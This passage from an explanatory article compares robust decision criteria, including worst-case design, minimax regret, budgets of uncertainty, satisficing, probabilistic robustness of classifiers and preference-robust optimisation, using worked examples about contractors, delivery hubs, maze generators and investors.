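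If values vary independently, it is harder for one tied option to be never worse than another and sometimes better. Suppose two collections of items tie when every item has its lowest value. If the first contains an uncertain item that the second lacks, the first is ahead whenever only that item is worth more than its lowest value. The second can therefore be never worse and sometimes better only if it contains all of the first's uncertain items.

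Classifiers can tie as well, as the thresholds of −1, 0.9 and 2 did against hostile inputs in the earlier example.

When part of the decision is made later, comparing only fixed plans can miss a better option. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a simplified radiotherapy example. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose somewhere between 50 and 60, and measurements halfway through treatment reveal the exact amounts. Doctors give the dose in two stages of 20 to 40 each and want to keep the total low, because healthy tissue absorbs a share of it.

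If the doctors fix both doses in advance, the total must be 60, so first doses of 25 and 35 look equally good in every case. But the doctors can adapt the second dose to the measurements. If both parts need 50, a first dose of 25 allows a total of exactly 50, while a first dose of 35 leads to at least 55. Both lead to a total of 60 in the worst case, so the lower first dose is better. Likewise, any first dose of 30 or less is better than any first dose above 30.

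### Reweighting that changes nothing

The mix of inputs that a classifier meets may change after training. *Distributionally robust* training prepares for this with an uncertainty set of distributions close to the training distribution. An imaginary adversary gives each example a weight r, with an average of 1, and tries to make the weighted loss as large as possible. A limit on divergence keeps the weights from straying too far from 1:

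$$\mathbb{E}[f(r)]\le\delta,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, such as (r − 1)².

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that with the 0-1 loss, this leads to the same choice of classifier as minimising the ordinary error. The adversary can only gain by shifting weight from correct answers to errors. Because f is convex, spreading the extra weight evenly over the errors uses up the least divergence. The worst-case error is therefore the ordinary error rate R times a common weight, and that weight depends only on R. For f(r) = (r − 1)², a short calculation gives

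$$R_{\text{worst}}=R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}.$$

With δ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 10 per cent becomes 31 per cent in the worst case, and 20 per cent becomes 48 per cent. The worst-case error doesn't depend on which examples the classifier gets wrong. It rises with the ordinary error, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

The proof requires that the adversary can weight every example separately and that the worst-case error is below 1. With δ = 0.5, the adversary can put all the weight on errors once R reaches two thirds, so all classifiers with at least that error rate have the same worst-case error of 1. The result also doesn't apply to adversarial training, where the adversary alters inputs instead of reweighting them. Two classifiers with the same clean error can differ greatly in how easily an adversary can push inputs across their decision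 boundaries.

In practice, training uses a surrogate loss, and the two methods can then produce different classifiers. Hu and colleagues show that with a standard surrogate, such as cross-entropy, the two methods still agree in an ideal case where the model can represent any function and the designer knows the true distribution. This holds at least for inputs to which the adversary gives any weight.

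In two-class problems with limited data, any solution that reweighted training reaches is also a possible solution of ordinary training with a steeper surrogate loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to outliers, but that is no reason to expect fewer errors on shifted data. In regression, however, designers usually train and test with the same loss, so reweighting can protect against shifts in the data.

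Hu and colleagues compared reweighted training with ordinary training 12 times, using linear classifiers on eight datasets. Reweighted training had the higher ordinary error every time, so by their theorem its worst-case error was no lower.

#### Giving the adversary less freedom

Their remedy is a smaller uncertainty set. The designer sorts the examples into groups, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection, and assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change. The adversary must then give every example in a group the same weight, so it can't single out the errors. With the same f and a moderate δ, the worst-case error becomes

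$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\times(\text{standard deviation of the groups' error rates}).$$

The next table compares two invented classifiers on two groups of equal size, with δ = 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Ordinary error | Worst case, free weights | Worst case, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 10 | 31.2 | 15.7 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 35.0 | 12.0 |

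A is the better choice under free weights, as it is under the ordinary error, but B is better under group weights because A would do badly if the second group became more common.

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, group-based training had the lowest error under the worst mix of groups. On the "adult" dataset, it reduced this error from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent but raised the ordinary error from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. The smaller set is therefore more useful here than the larger one, as long as the designer has chosen groups whose proportions might change.

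### Training tasks that no agent can solve

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers can let a second program, the generator, build the tasks the agent practises on. Under worst-case design, the generator builds tasks that make the agent's reward as low as possible. In a maze, the simplest way to do this is to wall off the goal. Every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions, then gets the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) identifies the same incentive to build unsolvable tasks.

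Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two policies and two environments.

| Policy | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 |

The worst-case rule picks A, which never achieves anything. Choosing A gives up 100 in the first environment to avoid losing 1 in the second, where neither policy can gain.

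Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for the agent's regret. Since the best possible reward is usually unknown, they train a second agent on the same tasks and use its reward as an estimate. If the goal can't be reached, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. If quicker solutions earn more, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. The mazes then get harder as the first agent improves.

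They tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, running 50 trials of each method on each maze. The table gives the percentage of successful trials in the two mazes for which they report exact figures.

| Maze | Random obstacles | Reward-minimising generator | Regret-based generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Agents trained with the reward-minimising generator did learn to handle easier layouts, and the mazes they solved in training were about as long as those solved by agents trained with random obstacles. The generator was also still learning, so it presumably left many goals reachable.

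The failure was clearer with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary applied forces to the robot's joints, and Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. After that, the reward-minimising adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The regret-based adversary kept the task solvable.

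Regret has since become the usual objective, according to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). The main theoretical reason, given in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), is that the agent can solve every solvable task if the rewards separate success clearly enough from failure and both sides reach an equilibrium. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regret-based generator can get stuck on tasks from which the agent has nothing left to learn. The method in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) therefore selects tasks that the agent solves sometimes but has not mastered.

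#### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can also write training tasks for themselves or other models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger, which writes the tasks, and a solver. The challenger is trained to minimise the solver's reward, like the first maze generator. Other methods stop rewarding difficulty when a task becomes impossible. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule in which the solver attempts each task k times and succeeds in a fraction s of the attempts. The challenger's reward is 1 − s, but only if s is strictly between 0 and 1.

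If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the challenger's expected reward under this rule is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^k.$$

With eight attempts, it is highest for tasks the solver gets right about 26 per cent of the time. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) finds an optimum of around 20 per cent for its own rule, which penalises tasks the solver never gets right.

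A moderate success rate doesn't guarantee that the solver can learn from a task. If a task's answer is a random number from 1 to 5, the solver will be right a fifth of the time however long it trains. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues more generally that a sufficiently capable challenger has several winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone may produce malformed or nearly identical tasks, so it penalises both and trains the solver on tasks where its answers vary a lot in quality.

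### How can a designer detect these failures?

The designer can check whether a guarantee is vacuous by comparing it with the guarantee of an option chosen without data. On the 100-kilometre road, a hub in the middle guarantees 2,500. A set with γ = 40 guarantees 2,400, so the prediction adds very little. For two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer guarantees an error of 50 per cent. The designer can also change the prediction and solve the problem again. If the decision stays the same, the set is probably too large for the data to matter.

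Kurtz and van Parys also plot how far the chosen hub's worst-case cost exceeds the lowest possible worst-case cost for each size of the set. If the excess is large at sizes that match the typical prediction error, the design is too conservative for ordinary use.

When several options tie in the worst case, the designer can search for one that does at least as well as the current choice in every case and better in one interior case, and switch to it without loss if the search succeeds. An exact search is impossible for neural networks, but designers can train several, select those with similar worst-case accuracy, and compare their accuracy on unaltered inputs and under milder attacks.

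For distributionally robust training, it helps to rank a few classifiers by both ordinary and worst-case error. If the rankings agree, the worst-case figure adds nothing, and separate error rates for each group will be more informative. The comparison should count actual errors rather than use surrogate loss, because reweighted training achieved the lowest worst-case surrogate loss in Hu and colleagues' tests and would have looked successful by that measure alone.

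For some training tasks, the designer can test directly whether they are solvable. In a maze, a program can search for a path to the goal, and Dennis and colleagues tracked the length of the shortest path throughout training. For other tasks, the designer can let a stronger agent try, and if it succeeds, the task is solvable. If it fails, the task may be impossible or merely too hard for both agents, but either way the weaker agent is unlikely to learn much from it yet.

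## Which other criteria keep protection at a lower cost?

Suppose a town has bids from four contractors to repair a bridge. Steel, concrete and timber may each run short, and some contractors add a surcharge when that happens. Prices are in thousands.

| Contractor | Base price | Steel short | Concrete short | Timber short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
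| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 13 | +8 | +2 | 0 |

Under worst-case design, the town assumes that all three materials run short. A and B would then cost 30 each, D 23 and C 20, so the town hires C. If nothing runs short, it pays twice what A would have charged.

If the town trusts an estimate that each material has a 10 per cent chance of running short, it can compare average prices instead. These are 12 for A, 13.8 for B, 20 for C and 14 for D, so it hires A. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because A has the lowest average price for any chance up to 30 per cent. But a steel shortage would triple A's price, and the town may not be able to afford that.

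### A budget of uncertainty

Bertsimas and Sim's method limits how many uncertain numbers are assumed to turn out badly at once. If the town plans for at most one shortage, the most it could pay is 30 for A, 18 for B, 20 for C and 21 for D, so it hires B. But B would cost 30 if everything ran short.

In a linear programme, consider the constraint that the sum of a_j x_j must not exceed b, where n of the coefficients a_j are uncertain. Each has an estimate ā_j and may differ from it by up to â_j. The designer chooses a number Γ between 0 and n, the budget of uncertainty, and requires

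$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j\;+\;\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j|x_j|\;\le\;b.$$

The second term is a safety margin equal to the sum of the Γ largest possible increases. With Γ = 0 the designer ignores uncertainty, and with Γ = n every coefficient takes its worst value, as in Soyster's method. If Γ is not a whole number, one further coefficient moves by a fraction of its range. The problem remains a linear programme because this margin equals the smallest value of Γq + Σp_j over non-negative q and p_j satisfying q + p_j ≥ â_j|x_j| for every j.

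One might expect the plan to fail whenever more than Γ coefficients rise. It fails much less often if the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, since some fall while others rise. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an exact upper bound on the chance of violating the constraint. For large n, it is approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

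With 200 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 33.9 keeps this chance below 1 per cent. To see why so few are enough, suppose that all 200 matter equally and that each rises or falls by its full range with equal probability. The number of rises minus the number of falls then has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14, so it exceeds 33.9 less than 1 per cent of the time. With five coefficients, the chance that all five rise is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent, so the designer needs full protection to get below 1 per cent.

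The same notes contain Bertsimas and Sim's results for a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit.

| Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value of the load | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.3% |
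| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.5 per cent of the value reduces the chance of overloading from one half to about 1 in 175. Removing the remaining risk means giving up another 4 per cent.

These probabilities depend heavily on the items' weights being independent. If the planner weighed all the items on the same faulty scale, the weights could all be too high at once, and a plan with Γ = 36.8 might fail half the time. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet report a similar bound for a different uncertainty set, also assuming independent coefficients. Each coefficient's deviation lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero, and the set contains all combinations of deviations whose Euclidean length is at most ρ. The chance of violating the constraint is then at most exp(−ρ²/2), however many coefficients there are.

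To keep the chance of failure to at most 1 per cent, ρ must be about 3. If each of 200 deviations is either 1 or −1, their combined length is always about 14, which is well above ρ, so the true case is never in the set. The plan still works at least 99 per cent of the time because the deviations mostly cancel out. This protection disappears if an opponent sets the coefficients, because the opponent can push them all in the same direction.

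### Constraints taken one at a time

Roos and den Hertog point out that a budget of uncertainty may have no effect on a robust plan if each uncertain number appears in a different constraint. Suppose two depots must each hold enough stock for local demand, which is normally 100 at each and may rise to 110 at one but not both. A robust plan must satisfy each constraint in every case, so it stocks 110 at both depots, just as it would if both demands could rise together.

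If neither depot may ever run short, this is unavoidable. If some shortage is tolerable, the designer can instead limit the total shortage over all constraints. Stocking 105 at each depot leaves the town at most 5 units short, because only one demand can rise. A designer who ignored the budget would calculate a maximum shortage of 10 units.

The largest total shortage is hard to compute for big problems, so Roos and den Hertog limit the expected total shortage instead. They assume that the designer knows each uncertain number's range, mean and average deviation from the mean, and they plan for the least favourable distribution that fits. They tested this on 61 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programmes, with the constraint limits uncertain by 1 per cent. In 47 of them, accepting a 1 per cent worse objective value removed more than 90 per cent of the expected constraint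 violation.

The method did even better on two problems with uncertain coefficients. It removed more than 80 per cent of the expected violation with a loss of 0.1 per cent in the objective, whereas full protection required losses of 2.9 and 5.1 per cent. It also gave usable plans for problems where no plan could satisfy every constraint in every case.

However, these gains come from tolerating some violations, which not every constraint allows. The tests give each uncertain number its own range and set no joint budget, so they don't measure how much conservatism results from treating constraints one at a time.

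### Minimax regret

Savage's rule chooses the decision whose largest regret is smallest. If f(x, p) is the cost of decision x in case p, the largest regret of x is

$$\max_{p\in P}\Big[f(x,p)-\min_{x'}f(x',p)\Big].$$

For the town, A's largest regret is 12, because A costs 30 if only steel is short and B would have cost 18. The largest regrets of B, C and D are 14, 10 and 5. The town therefore hires D, which is never the cheapest contractor but never costs more than 5 above the cheapest. Worst-case design doesn't limit this gap in mild cases.

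Keeping the largest regret small doesn't necessarily give good protection in bad cases. Kurtz and van Parys show this with their delivery hub, whose cost is the average squared distance to customers. The hub's regret is the squared distance between it and the customers' true average location, so minimax regret places the hub at the centre of all the possible averages.

Suppose the company predicts that all its customers will live at kilometre 30 of the 100-kilometre road, and is wrong by at most 10 kilometres on average. The customers' true average location is then between kilometres 20 and 40, so minimax regret puts the hub at kilometre 30, the same place a company that ignored uncertainty would choose. Worst-case design puts the hub at kilometre 40, which lowers the largest possible cost from 700 to 600.

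In Kurtz and van Parys's own example, which places a hub on a map instead of a road, minimax regret does worse than ignoring uncertainty. The hub it chooses costs more if the prediction is right, and its worst-case cost is higher for every size of prediction error. This can happen because minimax regret counts missed savings in good cases as much as losses in bad ones.

| Option | Good case | Predicted case | Bad case |
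|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 21 |

Option 2 costs more in both the predicted and the bad case, but its largest regret is 1, while option 1's is 8. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects option 2. Such choices seem imprudent to Kurtz and van Parys. That is a little harsh, since many people would risk losing 1 for a chance to save 8. Choosing option 2 is a failure only if the designer wanted protection against the bad case.

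Regret also depends on which other options are available, which is more awkward. Suppose a fifth contractor, who owns a stock of timber, charges 26 normally but only 6 if timber is short. The largest regrets become 24 for A and B, 14 for C, 17 for D and 16 for the new contractor. The town now hires C instead of D, although neither has changed its prices and the town doesn't want the new contractor. The new bid would not affect the choice under any of the other criteria so far.

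Kurtz and van Parys note that minimising the largest regret can also be intractable, even when the original problem is a simple linear programme. But regret can still guide a decision on an endless road, where worst-case design cannot. If customers are on average at most γ from where the company expected them, a hub at the predicted average has a regret of at most γ².

### Setting a target

People often find it easier to state the highest cost they would accept than to say how large an uncertainty set should be. Wang and colleagues' definition of robustness requires the cost to stay below a chosen threshold in every case and to change only slightly when the assumed case is slightly wrong.

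Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, starts from a target cost f₀ for the case where the prediction p₀ is right. It then looks for the design whose cost rises most slowly as the prediction gets worse:

$$\min_{x,\ \alpha\ge 0}\ \alpha\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x,p)\le f_0+\alpha\,d(p_0,p)\ \text{ for every } p,$$

where d(p₀, p) measures the size of the prediction error.

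In the road example, all customers are predicted to be at kilometre 0. If the company sets a target cost of at most 100 when the prediction is right, the hub can be at most 10 kilometres from them. With the hub at kilometre 10, the cost can't exceed 100 + 80γ, and no other location that meets the target has a limit that grows more slowly with γ. Worst-case design with γ = 10 also put the hub at kilometre 10.

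Kurtz and van Parys prove that under common assumptions, mainly that the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the unknown, at least one satisficing solution is also a worst-case design for some size of uncertainty set. A designer who sets a target is therefore choosing the size of the set indirectly. The satisficing guarantee is still more useful than the usual one, because its bound of 100 + 80γ applies to errors of every size. The worst-case design for γ = 10 guarantees a cost of at most 900 if the error is at most 10, but gives no guarantee for larger errors.

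The equivalence can fail if the designer must choose from a few separate options. Suppose the town sets a target of 18 and measures error by the number of shortages. C misses the target even with no shortages. D never costs more than 18 plus 3 per shortage, while the same guarantee requires a rate of 12 per shortage for A and 4 for B. The town hires D because its rate is the lowest, but worst-case design would not choose D for any limit on the number of shortages.

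Satisficing can also have no solution. On an endless road, a single customer far enough away can violate any guarantee of the form f₀ + αγ, so no hub location can meet such a guarantee.

### Regret against a designer who knew the size of the error

For wild predictions, which have no useful error limit, Kurtz and van Parys propose a criterion that they call globalised adversarial regret optimisation. Ordinary regret compares a design with what someone who knew the true case would have done. Their version uses a less demanding standard: a designer who knew how large the error could be, but not which case would occur. If P_γ contains all cases with an error of at most γ, the adversarial regret of a design x is

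$$A(x,\gamma)=\max_{p\in P_\gamma}f(x,p)-\min_{x'}\max_{p\in P_\gamma}f(x',p).$$

The method looks for one design that keeps this gap small for every γ in a range. The designer may also allow the gap to grow with γ at a chosen rate.

When customers on the 100-kilometre road are predicted at kilometre 0 and γ is between 0 and 50, the gap is the squared distance from the hub to kilometre γ. The table lists the gap for three hubs.

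| Hub | γ = 0 | γ = 10 | γ = 25 | γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 (ignores uncertainty) | 0 | 100 | 625 | 2,500 |
| km 25 | 625 | 225 | 0 | 625 |
| km 50 (worst case for γ = 50) | 2,500 | 1,600 | 625 | 0 |

The new method puts the hub at kilometre 25, where the gap is at most 625. Ordinary regret gives the same location in this example, because the customers' average location can only move in one direction from kilometre 0.

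The method also works well for the town. If the town knew there would be at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 shortages, the lowest prices it could guarantee would be 10, 18, 20 and 20, respectively. D's highest prices in those cases are 13, 21, 23 and 23, so D is always 3 above the best guarantee. Each of the other contractors is at least 10 above it in at least one case.

The smallest achievable gap can still be large, because sometimes no single design does well for every error size. If the worst-case cost rises linearly with γ, as it does for the hubs, a limit that is constant in γ only needs checking at the smallest and largest errors. The designer is then only balancing the predicted case against the worst one, which Kurtz and van Parys acknowledge is an older idea.

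#### Tests on simulated prices

Kurtz and van Parys tested the criterion on a purchasing problem in which a buyer chooses how much of each of 50 goods to buy to meet a requirement at the lowest cost. They generated 5,000 sets of prices, using 80 per cent of them to choose the purchases and the rest to test those choices. They repeated this for 25 combinations of requirements and price data.

With normally distributed prices, ordinary worst-case design did well only when the uncertainty set was very small. Enlarging the set beyond about 17 per cent of the size needed to cover 99 per cent of the training data raised both the average cost and the highest cost in the test. The sets that led to good decisions contained no price observations from the training data, so their formal guarantees did not apply to any of the test cases either. As with Bertsimas and Sim's budget, a set can help find a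 good plan even if it almost never contains the true values.

The new method gave better combinations of average and highest cost than the other methods, as long as it allowed the gap to grow somewhat with γ. Satisficing came close but was sensitive to the target. Ordinary regret, which could only be computed approximately, either gave the same purchases as ignoring uncertainty or did very badly.

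The results were less clear when a few prices were extremely high. Versions of the new method that allowed the gap to grow quickly had low average costs, but their highest costs were above those of most rivals. The worst-case, satisficing and regret methods protected better against the highest costs, but their 90th-percentile costs were higher than if the buyer had ignored uncertainty. The new method took about 6 seconds on normally distributed prices, while the others took about one second or less.

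These results are encouraging for one kind of simulated problem, but they don't show how the method would perform on predictions from a real neural network, the use that motivated it.

### Ignoring rare perturbations

For classifiers, the average criterion means training on random perturbations, and the worst-case criterion means adversarial training. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed something in between. The designer chooses a distribution of perturbations, such as a uniform one over the attack budget, and a tolerance ρ. An example counts as an error only if

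$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho.$$

The earlier classifier answers "positive" above zero, with perturbations of up to 1 in either direction. A positive example at 0.9 fails only if the perturbation is below −0.9, which covers 5 per cent of the allowed range. This counts as an error under adversarial training, but not under probabilistic robustness with ρ = 10 per cent. A positive example at 0.4 fails for 30 per cent of perturbations and counts as an error under both criteria.

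With a surrogate loss, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum loss over perturbations with the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. They prove that, for some high-dimensional problems, a classifier can resist most perturbations without losing any clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether networks classified images correctly under at least 99 per cent of perturbations, and their method scored six percentage points higher than any alternative they tried.

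A rough calculation shows why this kind of robustness is much easier to achieve. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights. An opponent who can change each number by up to r can change the total by 3,072r. Random changes within the same range mostly cancel out, so the change in the total has a standard deviation of only 32r. A margin of about 75r therefore withstands 99 per cent of random changes, but withstanding the opponent requires a margin about 41 times as large.

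*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this work alongside the targeted attack described earlier. The targeted attack has the opposite purpose, which is to make training and testing against an opponent stricter.

#### Between the average and the maximum

In 2021 Rice and colleagues had proposed another compromise, which Robey and colleagues describe. Instead of the maximum loss over perturbations, the designer minimises

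$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta))^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, it approaches the maximum loss, ignoring perturbations that have zero probability. Suppose 1 per cent of perturbations cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. The result is 0.01 for q = 1, 0.1 for q = 2, 0.63 for q = 10 and 0.95 for q = 100.

Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because its value has no clear connection with how robust the classifier will be. By contrast, ρ is the share of perturbations that the designer is willing to ignore. They also note that the expression is hard to compute during training. In the example, a sample of 50 random perturbations would miss all the harmful ones about 60 per cent of the time and give zero.

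#### Later results

Newer comparisons are less favourable to the 2022 method. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven image datasets. In most cases, adversarial training protected better against both random and worst-case perturbations than methods designed for probabilistic robustness, at little or no extra cost. This may be because, as in the linear example, a margin large enough to stop an opponent is far larger than random changes can overcome.

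The probabilistic methods were still more accurate on unaltered images, and their performance fell less between training and test images. They may therefore suit a camera that has to cope with sensor noise but not attackers, if accuracy on unaltered images matters more than a small improvement in noise resistance.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) tries to improve on both approaches by giving extreme cases less weight in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it resisted random perturbations better than the adversarial methods it was compared with, especially when the perturbations were large, but it was somewhat less robust to worst-case attacks. Adversarial training may also protect against random perturbations, but the best protection against them apparently still requires giving up some protection against worst-case attacks.

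### What if an opponent picks the case?

The next table shows what the town would pay under each criterion. The last two columns assume that a hostile supplier can cause shortages and chooses the ones that cost the town the most.

| Criterion | Contractor | No shortage | Supplier causes one | Supplier causes three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 10% chance of each shortage | A | 10 | 30 | 30 |
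| Budget of one shortage | B | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Worst case | C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Regret, adversarial regret or a target of 18 | D | 13 | 21 | 23 |

A guarantee that covers every case in a set still holds when an opponent picks the case. Worst-case design therefore limits the price to 20. Minimax regret still keeps the town within 5 of the cheapest contractor, but the supplier can make the town pay up to 23. The guarantees from satisficing and adversarial regret also hold, but they weaken as the opponent's reach increases.

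A budget of uncertainty is safe only if the opponent can't change more than Γ numbers. In the knapsack problem, someone who can tamper with at most 36 items cannot overload the vehicle if Γ = 36.8. If they can tamper with all 200, the 0.57 per cent figure does not apply, because it assumes the weights vary independently. Such a budget suits defences against sparse attacks on images, in which the opponent changes only a few pixels.

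Criteria that average over cases or ignore rare ones do not give comparable protection against an opponent, who will look for the cases that the designer treated as too unlikely to matter. If 1 per cent of allowed perturbations fool a classifier, an opponent who guesses at random needs about 100 attempts on average, and one who can follow the classifier's gradient may need only one. Roos and den Hertog's limit on expected violations has the same weakness, because the opponent can choose the case with the largest violation every time.

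Probabilities can still be useful for things the opponent doesn't control, such as how common each goal is among opponents. But for each goal, the designer should assume that the opponent will choose the perturbation that serves that goal best.

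## What if the unknown utility is the decision-maker's own?

So far the designer has known what it wanted and has mostly been uncertain about opponents, costs or prices. But people often can't say exactly how much they value different outcomes. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) mentions that the question may be hard to think through, people may lack information, or stakeholders may disagree. Someone who delegates a decision to a machine also has to describe what they want. In all these cases, the worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility, across every utility function that might be right, is highest.

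The decision-maker's own utility determines how good the result is, whereas an opponent's utility matters to the designer only because it determines the attack. Knowing that the decision-maker's utility lies between 0 and 1 barely helps.

### What the bounds alone imply

Suppose a machine can bring about any of n outcomes for its owner, or draw one by lottery, and its only information is that each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. All the utilities could be 0, so every option has a worst-case value of 0 and the worst-case rule doesn't favour any of them.

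We can exclude this function by requiring that some outcome be worth 1 and another be worth 0, without saying which. If a lottery produces outcome i with probability p_i, the worst utility function assigns 1 to the least likely outcome and 0 to all the others. The lottery's worst-case value is therefore its smallest probability. With n outcomes, this can't exceed 1/n, and only the uniform lottery reaches it. With ten outcomes, the machine should pick one uniformly at random, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.1.

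Minimax regret gives the same answer. If outcome j is the best, the regret is at most 1 − p_j, and it reaches this value when j is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. The largest regret is therefore 1 minus the smallest probability. This holds without the extra requirement, because an owner who values all outcomes equally can't regret any choice.

The uniform lottery depends on how the machine lists the outcomes. If the list is a park, a library and a car park, the owner gets a library with probability 1/3. If the machine lists a library with a red door and a library with a blue door as separate outcomes, the probability rises to 1/2.

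### Ranking the outcomes

Suppose a patient ranks three outcomes. Full recovery is worth 1, death 0, and living with mild symptoms some unknown m between 0 and 1. One treatment is certain to leave the patient with mild symptoms. The other brings full recovery with probability q and death otherwise.

The certain treatment has a worst-case value of 0, because m might be 0, while the risky one is worth q whatever m is. The worst-case rule, although very cautious about utilities, therefore selects the risky treatment even if it has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 99 per cent chance of killing the patient.

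Minimax regret is more moderate here. The certain treatment has a regret of q if m is 0, and the risky one has a regret of 1 − q if m is 1. The risky treatment therefore has the smaller maximum regret only if q is above 50 per cent.

Asking the patient one question can improve both answers. If the patient would rather have mild symptoms for sure than a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and a 40 per cent chance of death, m must be at least 0.6. The certain treatment then has a worst-case value of 0.6 and, when q is above 0.6, a largest regret of q − 0.6.

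| What is known about m | Worst-case rule takes the risk if | Minimax regret takes the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | q is above 0 | q is above 50% |
| at least 0.6 | q is above 60% | q is above 80% |

### Preference robust optimisation

*Preference robust optimisation* applies the worst-case rule to utility functions that fit what is known about a person. According to *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022), the approach goes back to Maccheroni's model of a conservative decision-maker who is unsure how to value outcomes, and Hu and Mehrotra later treated this model as a robust optimisation problem.

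*Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) combines a person's choices between particular lotteries with information about the general shape of their utility function. The function may be risk-averse, so that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. It may be S-shaped, meaning risk-seeking for losses and risk-averse for gains. Or it may be prudent, meaning the person would rather face an added risk when things have gone well than when they have gone badly.

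If an option can pay any of the amounts x₁ < … < x_N with probabilities p_j, the unknowns are the utilities u_j of those amounts. For a risk-averse person, the worst utility function solves

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_j p_j u_j$$

subject to

- u₁ = 0 and u_N = 1, which fix the scale;
- u_{j+1} ≥ u_j, because more money is never worse;
- (u_{j+1} − u_j)/(x_{j+1} − x_j) never increases with j, because the person is risk-averse;
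- Σ a_j u_j ≥ Σ b_j u_j whenever the person chose a lottery with probabilities a over one with probabilities b.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the utilities, so this is a linear programme. If the list of options is short, the decision-maker can solve it once for each option and pick the one with the highest result.

Armbruster and Delage illustrate their methods with a portfolio problem. A smaller, invented example shows what each kind of information contributes. An investor chooses among three funds, with payoffs in thousands. The last three columns give each fund's worst-case utility as the investor reveals more.

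| Fund | Payoff | More is better | Also risk-averse | Also prefers 50 for sure to a 70% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 for sure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 100 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 100 (50%) or 25 (50%) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.675 |

The best choice changes each time, from B to C to A. Risk aversion means that the utility of 25 is at least 0.25 and that of 50 is at least 0.5. The investor's answer raises the minimum for 50 to 0.7, and therefore the minimum for 25 to 0.35, since the first 25 must add at least as much utility as the second.

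Some comparisons don't depend on the worst case. Every risk-averse investor prefers C to B, because C is worth at least 0.625 and B is always worth 0.6. Economists call this kind of unanimous ranking stochastic dominance, and the method extends it to sets of utility functions that reflect a person's answers.

The investor's true utilities could be 0.55 for 25 and 0.7 for 50, which fit everything the investor has revealed. C would then have an expected utility of 0.775 and A only 0.7, so choosing A would lose 0.075.

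The measure of value matters too. Armbruster and Delage also consider a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person would find exactly as good. An extremely risk-averse investor would value C at little more than 25 and B at little more than nothing, so the rule that maximises the lowest certainty equivalent picks A once we know that the investor is risk-averse. When we measured expected utility, the least favourable investor for A was one who didn't mind risk.

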